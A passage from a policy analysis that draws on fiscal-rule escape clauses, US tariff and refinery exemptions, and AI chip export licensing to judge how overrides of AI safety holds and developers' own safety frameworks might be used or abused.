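The government breaches the limit openly and hides nothing. If it could not breach the limit openly, it would hide borrowing worth 1.5 percent of GDP instead. It borrows the same amount either way, but only the open breach appears in the accounts. Any fixed penalty above 1.5 is enough to prevent hiding when an open breach is possible, but the penalty would have to be above 4.5 if it were not.

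For AI, this supports combining an override with heavy penalties for misleading the panel, such as the criminal liability Abaluck proposed. These penalties work less well against pressure that involves no deception, such as lobbying for a friendlier panellist or a narrower question.

Developers will also shade the facts on which an override depends. Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that relying on it would have given the company an incentive to say that its own model added little risk, even if it added a lot. If the official has to publish the grounds for each override, outsiders can at least see which claim was decisive and check it against later events. When a panellist lowers a forecast from 62 to 45 percent, there may be no comparable claim to check.

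## What governments did with escape clauses in fiscal rules

A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's budget, such as a cap on its yearly deficit or total debt. An escape clause lets the government openly exceed the limit for a time, typically in a war, deep recession or natural disaster, instead of hiding the excess through creative accounting. Many countries also have a fiscal council, a permanent non-partisan body that assesses the government's budget plans and often checks whether it is keeping to the rule. Governments have used escape clauses often enough to show who asks for them and how long each use lasts.

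### How often governments use them

*Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), reports that 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule by the end of 2024. More than two-thirds of the rules contained an escape clause, over twice the share in 2000. Fewer than half of the countries with rules had a fiscal council.

Governments rarely used escape clauses before the pandemic. In an average year between 2010 and 2019, fewer than two countries had one active. The number rose to 52 in 2020, was still 36 in 2023, and fell to 10 in 2024.

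Many governments broke their fiscal rules in the 2010s without invoking an escape clause, so the low figure for that decade is not evidence of restraint. Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, estimate that about 60 percent of countries complied on average. Alonso and colleagues found that between 2009 and 2019, around 20 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of emerging ones exceeded their deficit limits, and about 60 percent of advanced economies exceeded their debt limits. These figures are rough, since some debt limits apply only at a future date, and one of the IMF's measures counts a country as compliant whenever its escape clause is active.

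In the financial crisis of 2008–09, most governments had no escape clause to invoke. Davoodi, Elger and colleagues (2022), in an earlier IMF paper also called *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, report that nearly 30 percent of countries with national rules changed or suspended them between 2008 and 2010. Many did so without a plan for returning to the limit. In the pandemic, far more governments had a procedure, but some still bypassed it. Panama's clause would have let the deficit rise by 2 percent of GDP, but the National Assembly passed a new law that allowed more. Poland's clause covered war and natural disaster but not disease, so the government had to add epidemics.

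Peru suspended its fiscal rule for two years by decree, with its fiscal council's support. Davoodi and colleagues say the government wanted more flexibility than the rule's escape clause allowed. In the 2020 IMF guidance note *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, Gbohoui and Medas add that the clause would have set conditions on how the government returned to the rule. Both may be true. A strict escape clause is of limited use if the government can suspend the whole rule more easily than meet the clause's conditions.

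### What the IMF asked governments to explain

Gbohoui and Medas recommend that a government that wants to invoke its escape clause explain its reasons, how these fit the triggers already in the law, how long the suspension will last, and how the budget will return to the limit afterwards. They also want the triggering event to be outside the government's control, and they recommend approval by parliament. Brazil came close to following this advice in 2020, when its government gave Congress its reasons, an estimate of the economic damage and an end date.

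Acalin and colleagues find that fiscal rules often specify in advance what triggers an escape clause, but that many don't limit how long a suspension can last. Governments often extended suspensions for three or four years, even after the shock had passed, and published little about how they would return to the limits. Four years after the pandemic began, about 40 percent of advanced economies and 60 percent of developing ones were still above their deficit limits, by a median of 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP. The pandemic also left governments with more debt and higher spending, so the escape clauses didn't necessarily cause these overruns.

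More than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules also revised them between 2020 and 2024, and Alonso and colleagues report that nearly half of the countries loosened their targets.

Governments did not always follow even the first half of the advice closely. India activated its clause in February 2020, before the pandemic had damaged its economy. According to Davoodi and colleagues, it did so partly because a cut in corporate income tax, which was within the government's control, had widened the deficit.

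### The European Union's general and national clauses

The EU's general escape clause loosens the budget rules for all member states at once. In March 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded that the pandemic met the clause's condition of a severe downturn in the euro area or the Union as a whole. The member states' finance ministers agreed within days. This was the clause's first use, and it met little opposition. But the activation had no fixed end date, and the EU kept the clause in force until the end of 2023, by then citing a second real shock, the war in Ukraine.

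The EU also has a national escape clause, which a single country can request. The Commission assesses the request, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, decides. In 2025 the Commission encouraged governments to use this clause to rearm against Russia. On 8 July the Council activated it for 15 countries (Council of the EU 2025). Each could exceed its spending limits by up to 1.5 percent of GDP for four years (The Sofia Globe, *EU ministers activate flexibility in EU fiscal rules for Bulgaria*). The 15 included Hungary and Slovakia, whose governments were considered friendly to Moscow (Euronews 2025).

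Bulgaria's fiscal council expressed reservations about activating the clause, according to BTA's *Fiscal Council Expresses Reservations about Defence Spending Increase in Bulgaria*, but the Council of the EU activated it for Bulgaria. Pench, in *Dilemmas for the EU*, called the 1.5 percent cap legally questionable and unlikely to be enforced. The European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, accepted the clause but warned that it should not become "a backdoor for broader fiscal loosening".

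In June 2026, after the US-Israeli war on Iran had raised fuel prices, the Commission agreed that countries could also use part of the defence allowance to reduce their dependence on fossil fuels. The limit is 0.3 percent of GDP a year and 0.6 percent in total, within the existing 1.5 percent. The guidelines contain only an indicative list of eligible measures, and the Commission judges measures case by case, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports.

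There were more signs of political pressure here. Modern Diplomacy's *EU Fiscal Board Criticizes Relaxed Energy Rules* (2026) reports that Italy had asked for flexibility ahead of elections. In Euractiv's *Crise énergétique : les craintes du marché obligataire entravent les plans de l'UE*, some EU officials said the change had achieved the Commission president's main aim, placating Italy's prime minister. The European Fiscal Board's chair, Pieter Hasekamp, objected that the geopolitical case was less obvious than it had been for defence, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*. Italy applied in September, and the Commission gave a positive assessment in October, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). The Council approved the request on 9 November, as Bonini (2026) reports in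 *Difesa ed energia, anche il Consiglio approva la flessibilità di spesa*.

Yet by mid-September only Italy and Greece had asked to use the new flexibility for energy, although 18 of the 27 governments had used the clause for defence. Analysts told Euractiv that other governments feared a bad reaction from bond markets when borrowing costs were at their highest since 2008. Lenders were in effect charging for the override, much like the fixed cost in Lohmann's model, except that nobody had designed this charge. It depends on market conditions, so it could be much lower in a calmer year.

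The defence clause expires after 2028. Heimberger (2026), in *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, expects strong pressure for spending cuts after that, with social spending the most exposed. If Heimberger is right, governments will have a strong reason to ask for an extension.

### Germany's unused pandemic borrowing

Germany's constitution limits the federal government's deficit, after allowing for the business cycle, to 0.35 percent of GDP. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can lift the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency beyond the state's control. To do so, it needs a majority of all its members and must adopt a repayment plan. It lifted the limit for 2020, 2021 and 2022.

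The government did not need all the borrowing that the Bundestag had authorised for 2021. In early 2022 a new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats retroactively amended the 2021 budget to move €60 billion of unused borrowing permission into a climate and energy fund, for use in later years. The coalition argued that public investment would help the economy recover from the pandemic. The opposition Christian Democrats thought the coalition was evading the limit, and 197 of their members of parliament challenged the amendment in the Federal Constitutional Court.

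On 15 November 2023 the court declared the amendment void. It accepted that the Bundestag has some latitude to judge whether there is an emergency and how to respond. But the Bundestag must explain how the borrowing will help overcome that emergency, and the longer ago the emergency was, the more detailed the explanation must be. The court also held that the Bundestag can't save up emergency borrowing permission from one year for use in later ones, or amend a year's budget after the year has ended.

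The government froze much of its new spending. In December the Bundestag lifted the limit for 2023 as well, largely to cover energy subsidies the government had already paid. Arguments about the limit helped bring down the coalition in November 2024. In March 2025 the Christian Democrats, who had just won an election, joined the Social Democrats and Greens to change the constitution. They exempted defence spending above 1 percent of GDP from the limit and allowed a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate.

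The court stopped an override that was no longer tied to its original emergency, but within a year and a half politicians had rewritten the rule. The constitutional change was still an improvement in one respect, because it was a public decision about how much Germany should borrow and for what, whereas the 2022 amendment had presented climate investment as pandemic relief.

### Colombia's suspension against its council's advice

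Colombia suspended its fiscal rule in 2020 and 2021 and then reformed it, giving its fiscal council, the Autonomous Fiscal Rule Committee, more independence. But a government body chaired by the finance minister decides whether to invoke the escape clause. The clause requires an extraordinary event that threatens the country's economic stability, and the government must ask the council for an opinion but can ignore it.

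In June 2025 Colombia's finance ministry asked to suspend the rule for three years, citing weak tax revenue, high interest payments and spending that the law made hard to cut. The council advised against the suspension because it did not think the conditions for using the clause had been met. The problems the ministry cited were long-standing, and the government's over-optimistic revenue forecasts had contributed to them. The government suspended the rule anyway and projected a deficit of 7.1 percent of GDP for the year. Before the end of the month, the rating agencies S&P and Moody's downgraded Colombia's debt.

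Alonso and colleagues note that countries generally choose triggers outside the government's control and have fiscal councils review them to prevent abuse. Colombia's rules formally included both safeguards. The council issued an opinion telling voters and lenders that the facts didn't justify using the clause, which may have made the suspension more expensive but didn't prevent it. The German court was able to stop a government because the court's decision was binding.

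### Medicare fees and automatic cuts in the United States

In 1997 the US Congress adopted a formula to control what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The formula set a target for total spending on doctors' services, based partly on economic growth. If spending exceeded the target, the fee for each service would automatically fall. No official could waive a cut, but Congress could pass a law to stop it.

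The formula cut fees by about 5 percent in 2002. Doctors' organisations, led by the American Medical Association, campaigned hard against further cuts and warned that many doctors would stop taking Medicare patients. From 2003 Congress postponed every cut, passing 17 temporary fixes. It missed the deadline once, in June 2010, and reversed a cut of about 21 percent that had already taken effect.

Each postponement made the next cut harder to accept, because the formula was designed to recover past overspending. As a simplified example, if a formula requires a 5 percent cut each year and Congress postpones it for three years, the cut due in the fourth year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. By 2015 the actual cut due was again about 21 percent. Congress then repealed the formula by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law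 would add $141 billion to deficits over about ten years, and some budget hawks objected.

The doctors were well organised and had a good argument. The formula cut every doctor's fees when total spending rose, so a doctor gained nothing by ordering fewer unnecessary tests. In the lobbying model's terms, many of these overrides may have corrected a bad rule, which would mean g was high. But lobbying costs were also high, because the doctors had to campaign again every time a temporary fix ran out.

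The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 (PAYGO) is a broader attempt to control deficits automatically. The White House budget office keeps a running score of how much new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. If the score shows a net increase at the end of the year, the president must order cuts to certain programmes, including a cut of up to 4 percent to Medicare payments. Social Security pensions are exempt.

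Between 2010 and 2025 no president had to order these cuts, although Congress passed several laws that would have required them. In December 2017 Congress waived the cuts that its tax law would have caused. It postponed those due after the 2021 pandemic relief law, and in November 2025 it cleared the score from another large tax law passed that summer. It usually did this with a few lines in a spending bill that had to pass for other reasons, so few members had to defend the decision separately. Hospitals and doctors lobbied against the Medicare cuts, but members of Congress also had their own reasons not to cut popular programmes to pay for laws they had just passed.

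Both American rules were automatic by the definition used here, because no official could lift a cut in an individual case. Congress, which wrote the rules, could still lift a cut whenever it liked. An AI company that writes its own commitment can likewise lift it at any time.

### Real shocks and organised constituencies

One useful test of an override is that it would not have happened without the event cited to justify it. The overrides of 2020 clearly pass. Dozens of countries with different governments and lobbies invoked their escape clauses that year, which the pandemic explains much better than lobbying does. The use of the EU's defence clause also passes on the whole, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed how much many countries thought they needed to spend on defence.

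The German transfer fails the test, because the coalition wanted to invest in climate policy whether or not there had been a pandemic. Colombia's suspension seems to fail too, as its council could not point to a new event. In both cases the government itself wanted to spend more than the rule allowed, and no single industry bought the decision. This is closer to the time inconsistency of a well-meaning regulator than to the sale of a waiver.

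Italy had an economic reason to request the energy extension, because fuel prices had risen, but it also faced elections. The Commission granted the request by widening an existing clause meant for something else.

Medicare is the best example of organised lobbying by the people affected. Each cut had a known date and size and fell on a profession that could calculate its losses, while the savings would have gone in small amounts to taxpayers. A hold on an AI model would create the same imbalance.

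Even a justified suspension of a fiscal rule can outlast its cause. Most of the 36 countries with an active escape clause in 2023 had probably needed one in 2020, but the case for keeping it was weaker by 2023. People come to depend on the extra spending, so a government that wants to end the suspension faces opposition that didn't exist when it began. This is a good reason for suspensions to end automatically, so that people who want one to continue have to make their case again.

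### Whether a well-written clause improves budgets

Eichengreen and Gupta, in *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, review the research for the IMF's evaluation office. Most studies associate fiscal rules with smaller deficits and lower debt. Several, including Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis (2023), find that rules restrain governments more when the rules have a well-specified escape clause, strict enforcement, a strong legal basis and allowance for the business cycle. But these features often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the escape clause.

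Countries that care about their finances may also write better rules, so better budgets under those rules may reflect that attitude instead of the rules themselves. Caselli and Reynaud (2020) find no significant effect of fiscal rules on budget balances overall, but some evidence that well-designed rules help. Alonso and colleagues compare countries using an index of rule strength that gives higher scores for escape clauses, among other features. Higher scores are associated with smaller breaches of the deficit limit in advanced economies, but there is no statistically significant relationship in developing ones.

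A strict rule can deepen a recession if it forces a government to cut spending or raise taxes while the economy is shrinking. Lim (2020) finds that fiscal rules do make budget policy amplify the business cycle in this way. But Keita and Turcu (2022) find no such effect in countries with fixed exchange rates, and find that rules make budget policy dampen the cycle in countries with flexible rates. Bova, Carcenac and Guerguil (2014) find less amplification under newer rules that have well-defined escape clauses, strong enforcement and targets adjusted for the cycle. Ardanaz and others (2020) find that when governments reduce their deficits, those with rigid rules cut public investment, while those with more flexible rules do not.

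There is reasonable evidence that flexibility makes fiscal rules less harmful in bad times, but less evidence that it makes governments obey them. Acalin and colleagues conclude that flexibility is necessary but insufficient, because compliance stayed low after countries added escape clauses.

What happens after a breach may matter more, and some rules state in advance how the government must return to the limit. A study that Alonso and colleagues describe compared countries that had adopted such rules with a weighted combination of similar countries that had not. After a year, the gap between the adopters' borrowing rates and those of a safe government was about 0.75 percentage points smaller than the comparison group's. Lenders apparently found these promises more believable, although this doesn't show that the governments kept them.

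### How far the comparison carries to AI

Governments can repair many budget mistakes. Switzerland records extraordinary deficits in a separate account and must make up for them over the next six years. An AI regulator that lifted a hold early could do something similar by imposing a longer hold on the developer's next model. That would restore some of the incentive to prepare, but a longer hold couldn't recover stolen weights or undo an attack.

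The difference matters a great deal in the earlier example. There, the automatic rule is better if an official wrongly lifts more than 17 percent of the justified holds, even if the official catches every false alarm. If society could later undo half of the harm, each wrongful override would lose 30 instead of 80, and the limit would rise to 44 percent. Fiscal rules can therefore withstand much misuse that an AI rule could not.

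Reputation should also restrain governments more than it would an AI regulator. Governments publish their deficits every year, and lenders can charge them more after a breach, whereas investors might even welcome an AI waiver because it would let a developer start selling its model. Yet about 40 percent of countries don't comply with their fiscal rules.

Fiscal experience is least informative about false alarms. A government that invokes an escape clause argues that keeping to the limit would do too much damage, as in the hospital emergency, and rarely that its deficit is smaller than the figures show. Outsiders can often judge the claim of damage, since a pandemic or a war is visible to everyone. A developer is more likely to argue that the panel was wrong about the developer's model, and the developer would hold much of the evidence for that.

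## Who obtains exemptions when companies can apply for them

A government can excuse itself by invoking a fiscal escape clause, but an AI developer that wants a hold lifted would have to persuade someone else, much as an importer does when it asks officials for relief from a tariff. American companies have made tens of thousands of such requests. The government has published many of the decisions, so economists can check whether companies that donated or lobbied did better than other applicants.

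### Donations and tariff exclusions

From 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on most imports from China, but companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exclude particular products. The office said it would consider whether the product was available outside China, how much the tariff would harm American interests, and whether the product mattered to China's industrial strategy. Reviewers used judgment in applying these criteria, and applicants had no formal right of appeal.

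Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied 7,015 requests from publicly traded companies, of which officials approved 14.6 percent. They estimated how approval varied with a company's political donations and lobbying expenses in the 2016 election cycle, relative to its assets, controlling for company size, profits, industry and product. The last column below shows their estimates multiplied by the average spending in the sample.

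| Type of spending | Effect of one standard deviation more | Rough change in approvals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.9 points | +93 |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.4 points | −72 |
| Lobbying | +2.2 points | +74 |

Republicans held the presidency at the time. The net gain is about 94 of the 1,022 approvals, but political spending changed the outcome of more decisions than that.

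The donations were cheap compared with what companies stood to gain. Fotak and colleagues estimated from share prices that an approval was worth about $51 million to the median company. By their figures, a company with $7.3 billion in assets that had given Republicans an extra $44,000 could expect about $2 million more from each request. The $51 million estimate seems high for a one-year exclusion on one product, but the donation would have paid off even if the estimate were ten times too large.

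The companies made these donations about two years before the tariffs, so they can't have been trying to buy exclusions. Donors might still differ from other companies in ways that affect the merits of their requests. The results for donations held up when Fotak and colleagues compared companies within the same state, left out the industries that give most to Republicans, and controlled for the number of employees. The result for lobbying was no longer statistically significant in these tests. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg (2024), in *Section 301 and politics*, also found that exclusions were more likely in counties where Republicans had a larger share of the vote.

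The penalty for donating to Democrats is the hardest finding to explain without partisan bias, because such a donation doesn't weaken a company's request. BNN Bloomberg's *Donations improved odds of avoiding Trump tariffs, study finds* (2024) reports that Stephen Vaughn, who oversaw the process as the trade office's general counsel, called any suggestion of partisan bias "utterly false" and said that career staff reviewed the requests.

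Fotak and colleagues estimate that a product on a list of China's strategic industries was 67 percentage points less likely to win an exclusion, and explain that officials almost never approved such products. But in their comparison of averages, these products make up 62 percent of approved requests and 35 percent of rejected ones. The two results are hard to reconcile, which leaves some doubt about how well the study separates political ties from the strength of a request.

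If the estimates are roughly correct, political spending changed a fairly small share of decisions. If officials would have decided every case correctly without it, the spending led them to approve about 3 percent of the requests they should have refused and to refuse about 8 percent of those they should have approved. With the same error rates, the override in the earlier AI example would be worth about 46 per trigger before lobbying costs, compared with 40 for the automatic rule.

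That is encouraging for overrides, but a delay to a leading AI model would probably cost its developer far more than $51 million. An average over thousands of modest requests may be a poor guide to how officials would treat one company with billions at stake.

### Whether the lobbyists had better claims

Lobbyists may succeed because they represent the companies that a tariff hurts most. Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, studied all 52,746 requests, of which 12.9 percent succeeded. They used lobbying disclosures to identify the companies that had lobbied on these tariffs. Lobbying raised the chance of approval by 10 to 16 percentage points. It did little or nothing for the smallest companies and more for larger ones. But companies with subsidiaries in China did badly, even though many were large.

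Eldes and colleagues think lobbying worked mainly as a signal. It costs money, so a company that lobbies is probably facing serious harm, and officials who could approve only a few requests favoured the companies that mattered most to the economy. The researchers doubt that companies traded political support for exclusions, because most of the lobbying targeted Congress, which did not make the decisions.

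*The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process* (Yan, 2025) finds a smaller effect, about 5 percentage points, after grouping subsidiaries with their parent companies. Of the 203 corporate groups that lobbied, 89 won no exemptions. In Yan's model, lobbying reduces the total economic loss from the tariffs by about 18 percent, because officials learn which products most need relief and also set lower tariffs in the first place. The model assumes that lobbying conveys information and leaves the government's political priorities unchanged, so it shows that lobbying could have been useful but doesn't test whether officials were also rewarding their friends.

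The signalling explanation is less reassuring for AI. Harm to American companies was one of the official grounds for a tariff exclusion, so evidence of a company's losses was relevant. A developer's heavy spending to lift a hold shows that the hold is expensive for the developer, which everyone already knew, but gives almost no evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

### Published inquiries and presidential judgement

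A more formal procedure might resist influence better. The Commerce Department ran a separate exclusion process for steel and aluminium tariffs. It posted requests publicly and invited objections, and an inspector general monitored the process. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 of these requests and found no link between political spending and approval.

But officials approved 89 percent of the requests in that sample, which left less room for favouritism. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General also warned of an appearance of improper influence in the process, in *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (October 2019). Shalal reported that the department had an unofficial appeals process, had changed its review criteria after talking to a company that objected to a decision, and had not fully documented more than 100 meetings and calls.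 In a later audit, the Office of Inspector General found that officials had denied requests based on incomplete and contradictory information.

Jackie Walorski, a Republican member of Congress, saw "a thumb on the scale favoring objectors", according to MLex's *Metal tariff exclusion report 'extremely troubling,' House Republican says* (2019). The objectors were largely American metal producers who gained from the tariffs. A study of applicants' donations would not detect influence exerted by phone call.

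Anti-dumping cases are more formal still. An American industry complains that foreign companies are selling goods at unfairly low prices, and the Commerce Department calculates how far the prices fall below fair value. The International Trade Commission, a bipartisan agency, then holds hearings and publishes its reasons for deciding whether the imports have injured the industry. If both agencies find for the industry, duties follow and the president has no say. But Eldes and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Drope and Hansen that linked lobbying and political donations to favourable rulings by the commission. Badly injured industries may have more reason to lobby, so the link doesn't prove that lobbying or donations changed the rulings, but it suggests that statutory criteria and a public inquiry don't make a procedure immune to influence.

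Safeguard cases concern import surges and don't require unfair pricing. The same commission investigates them, but the president decides. Between 2002 and 2005 the commission found in four cases that import surges from China had disrupted an American industry, and George W. Bush refused relief every time. In 2009 it made a similar finding about tyres, and Barack Obama imposed tariffs at the request of the steelworkers' union.

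Politics could explain the difference, since the union was an ally of Obama's party. But the law also required presidents to weigh the wider costs of protection, and Bush gave those costs as his reason for refusing it. Five cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, the president could set aside the experts' finding, just as Colombia's government could ignore its fiscal council.

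### Small refineries and the meaning of hardship

Under the US Renewable Fuel Standard, refiners must blend biofuels such as ethanol into their fuel or buy credits from companies that have done so. A small refinery can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for an exemption if compliance would cause it "disproportionate economic hardship". The EPA consults the Department of Energy before it decides.

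The words of the law have stayed the same, but the results have not.

| Date of decisions | Petitions decided | Full or partial exemptions |
|---|---:|---:|
| April and June 2022 | 105 | 0 |
| August 2025 | 175 | 140 |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 | 29 |

The 2022 denials included 36 petitions for a single year, 31 of which the first Trump administration had approved in 2019. The Biden administration's EPA reasoned that every refiner pays about the same for credits and recovers the cost in the price of fuel, so no refinery suffers disproportionately. The second Trump administration's EPA rejected this reasoning and relied largely on the Department of Energy's scores for individual refineries. Biomass Magazine's *EPA issues decisions on 34 SRE petitions* reports that in the most recent batch, 18 refineries won full exemptions and 11 won exemptions from half of their obligations. These exemptions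 removed nearly 1.8 billion gallons of required blending, according to Law360's *EPA Grants 29 Small Refiners Renewable Fuel Exemptions*.

Courts overturned both exemptions and denials. In 2020 a federal appeals court struck down three exemptions, partly because the refineries had let earlier ones lapse, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading of the law in 2021. In 2023 and 2024, appeals courts threw out most of the denials the EPA had issued in 2022. The EPA therefore had to reconsider many petitions regardless of who was president, and those rulings partly explain the swing from no exemptions to 80 percent.

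The agency changed its view of a difficult economic question when the party in power changed. It may have done so in good faith, but refiners and ethanol producers both have reason to put effort into elections as well as petitions. Similarly, if a minister could lift an AI hold on grounds of "undue hardship", one election could turn that power into a general exemption or end its use.

Ethanol producers and farmers are well organised and have fought exemptions for years. The Renewable Fuels Association, which represents ethanol producers, objected to another set of approvals in August 2026, as the title of AgWired's *RFA Disappointed with EPA SRE Approvals* (2026) indicates. The EPA has since made a plan to restore the lost biofuel volume, according to AgriNews' *EPA grants small refinery exemptions* (2026). If larger refiners have to make up that volume, they will have a reason to oppose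 exemptions too.

### Pollution exemptions by email

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollutants for up to two years at a time. The president must determine that the technology needed to comply is not available and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. No president appears to have used this power before 2025.

In March 2025 the EPA set up an email address where companies could request exemptions from nine recent rules, and gave them until the end of the month. In April Donald Trump exempted coal plants belonging to 47 companies from tighter limits on mercury and other pollutants. In July he exempted dozens of chemical plants and facilities that sterilise medical equipment, along with several iron ore processing plants. In November he exempted coke plants. The proclamations named the exempted plants, but the government did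 not publish the requests as they arrived, so outsiders could not easily tell which companies had applied without getting an exemption.

The reasons published in each proclamation were also only general: the necessary technology was not commercially available, and the industry mattered to national security. There was no explanation of why a particular plant could not comply. When the EPA adopted the coal-plant rule in 2024, it concluded that most plants already met the main limit.

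Some of the companies probably had good claims. Equipment can take years to order and install, and hospitals depend on the sterilisation facilities for about half of all sterile medical devices. But companies with weak claims received the same explanation as those with good ones.

Environmental groups sued in June 2025, arguing that the exemptions did not meet the law's conditions. They faced a harder task than the challengers in the refinery cases because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies' decisions does not cover the president.

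### Licences for AI chips

The closest existing equivalent to an override of an AI commitment is a licence to export AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China chips above certain performance thresholds, which act as the trigger. Until recently, officials normally refused licence applications.

Since 2023 the main threshold has been a score of 4,800, which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. Such a score leaves little room for dispute, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed products to fall below the limits. The first set led the government to tighten its thresholds in 2023. Nvidia then made the H20, which scores about 2,400.

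In April 2025 the Trump administration overrode the rule by halting exports of the H20, even though the chip fell below the threshold. It reversed this decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these exports.

The next override was much larger because it covered the H200, a more powerful chip that scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. In late 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the government began considering applications individually, subject to security conditions. The change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Officials later approved sales to ten Chinese companies,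 including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Huang had direct access to the president. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he and the president brokered the arrangement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the licensing agency, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

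The government also had a financial reason to approve them. The chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, which let the government charge a 25 percent tariff. On the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter that ended in October 2026, that would come to about $600 million. Like the contributions in the lobbying model, this revenue makes a licence more attractive for reasons unrelated to security, although it goes to the public and not to any official.

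### Opposition from Washington and Beijing

The H200 arrangement infuriated security hawks in Washington, who wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese laboratories. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block such exports, much as it can block arms sales. Under existing law, legislators could question officials about a licence but could not vote on it.

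Beijing delayed the sales more effectively at first. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China then began to let in limited numbers. Chinese buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

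American policy tightened again that month. Huang resigned amid allegations about his personal relationships. Technopolis News reported that one of them was with the head of a company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Within days the Commerce Department issued new controls. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called them long-awaited and a sign that the affair was influencing policy.

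The controls took effect on 19 November. They require licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. They also cover exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The licensing agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. House Democrats have asked for records on whether officials mishandled a smuggling investigation involving Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

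On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, so the future of the licensing arrangement is unclear.

Nvidia's case for the sales went beyond self-interest. Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry, and supporters of exports add that it would help Chinese chipmakers grow. Beijing's behaviour gives this some support, since it restricted the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. But Chinese companies wanted more chips than Beijing would let them import, which suggests that the chips would also have helped them build better AI. A well-informed official could have supported or opposed the sales, but security concerns alone do not easily explain why the policy changed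 direction so often within twenty months.

### Who was in a position to object

Opponents seem to have influenced exemption decisions when they had a formal role. Congress used to suspend tariffs on particular imports through bills that needed unanimous consent, so a single legislator could block a suspension. *Protection for Free* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) describes how companies could influence these decisions both by spending on lobbying and by simply stating their objections. According to a summary by Fotak and colleagues, it found that suspensions became less likely when other companies voiced opposition. Objecting was an effective way to stop a suspension and required little spending.

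The other procedures gave opponents less power. Ethanol producers could sue over refinery exemptions, but usually only after the EPA had granted them. People living near the exempted plants had no hearing before the president decided. Advocates of strict chip controls were numerous and well connected, but policy shifted toward their position only after a scandal. Objectors can be self-interested too, as the steel case shows.

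Publicity alone was a weaker safeguard. The trade office published its decisions on Chinese imports, and anyone could look up the applicants' donations. Fotak and colleagues found that when a company with relatively weak Republican ties won an exclusion, its share price rose by about 2 percent more than overall market movements would predict, while companies with stronger ties saw no clear rise. Investors had apparently considered these ties and expected the better-connected companies to win. Officials kept approving those companies' requests even though the decisions and donations were public.

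## Overrides in AI companies' own safety frameworks

A developer that wants to depart from its own safety framework has to persuade only its own executives, and sometimes its board, whereas a company that wants a tariff exclusion has to persuade an official. Executives and directors are also responsible for the company's revenue, so they may feel pressure to release a model even if nobody outside lobbies them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to apply its own framework to a threshold it had reached or was about to reach.

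### Anthropic's exceptions before 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, except in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would also help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

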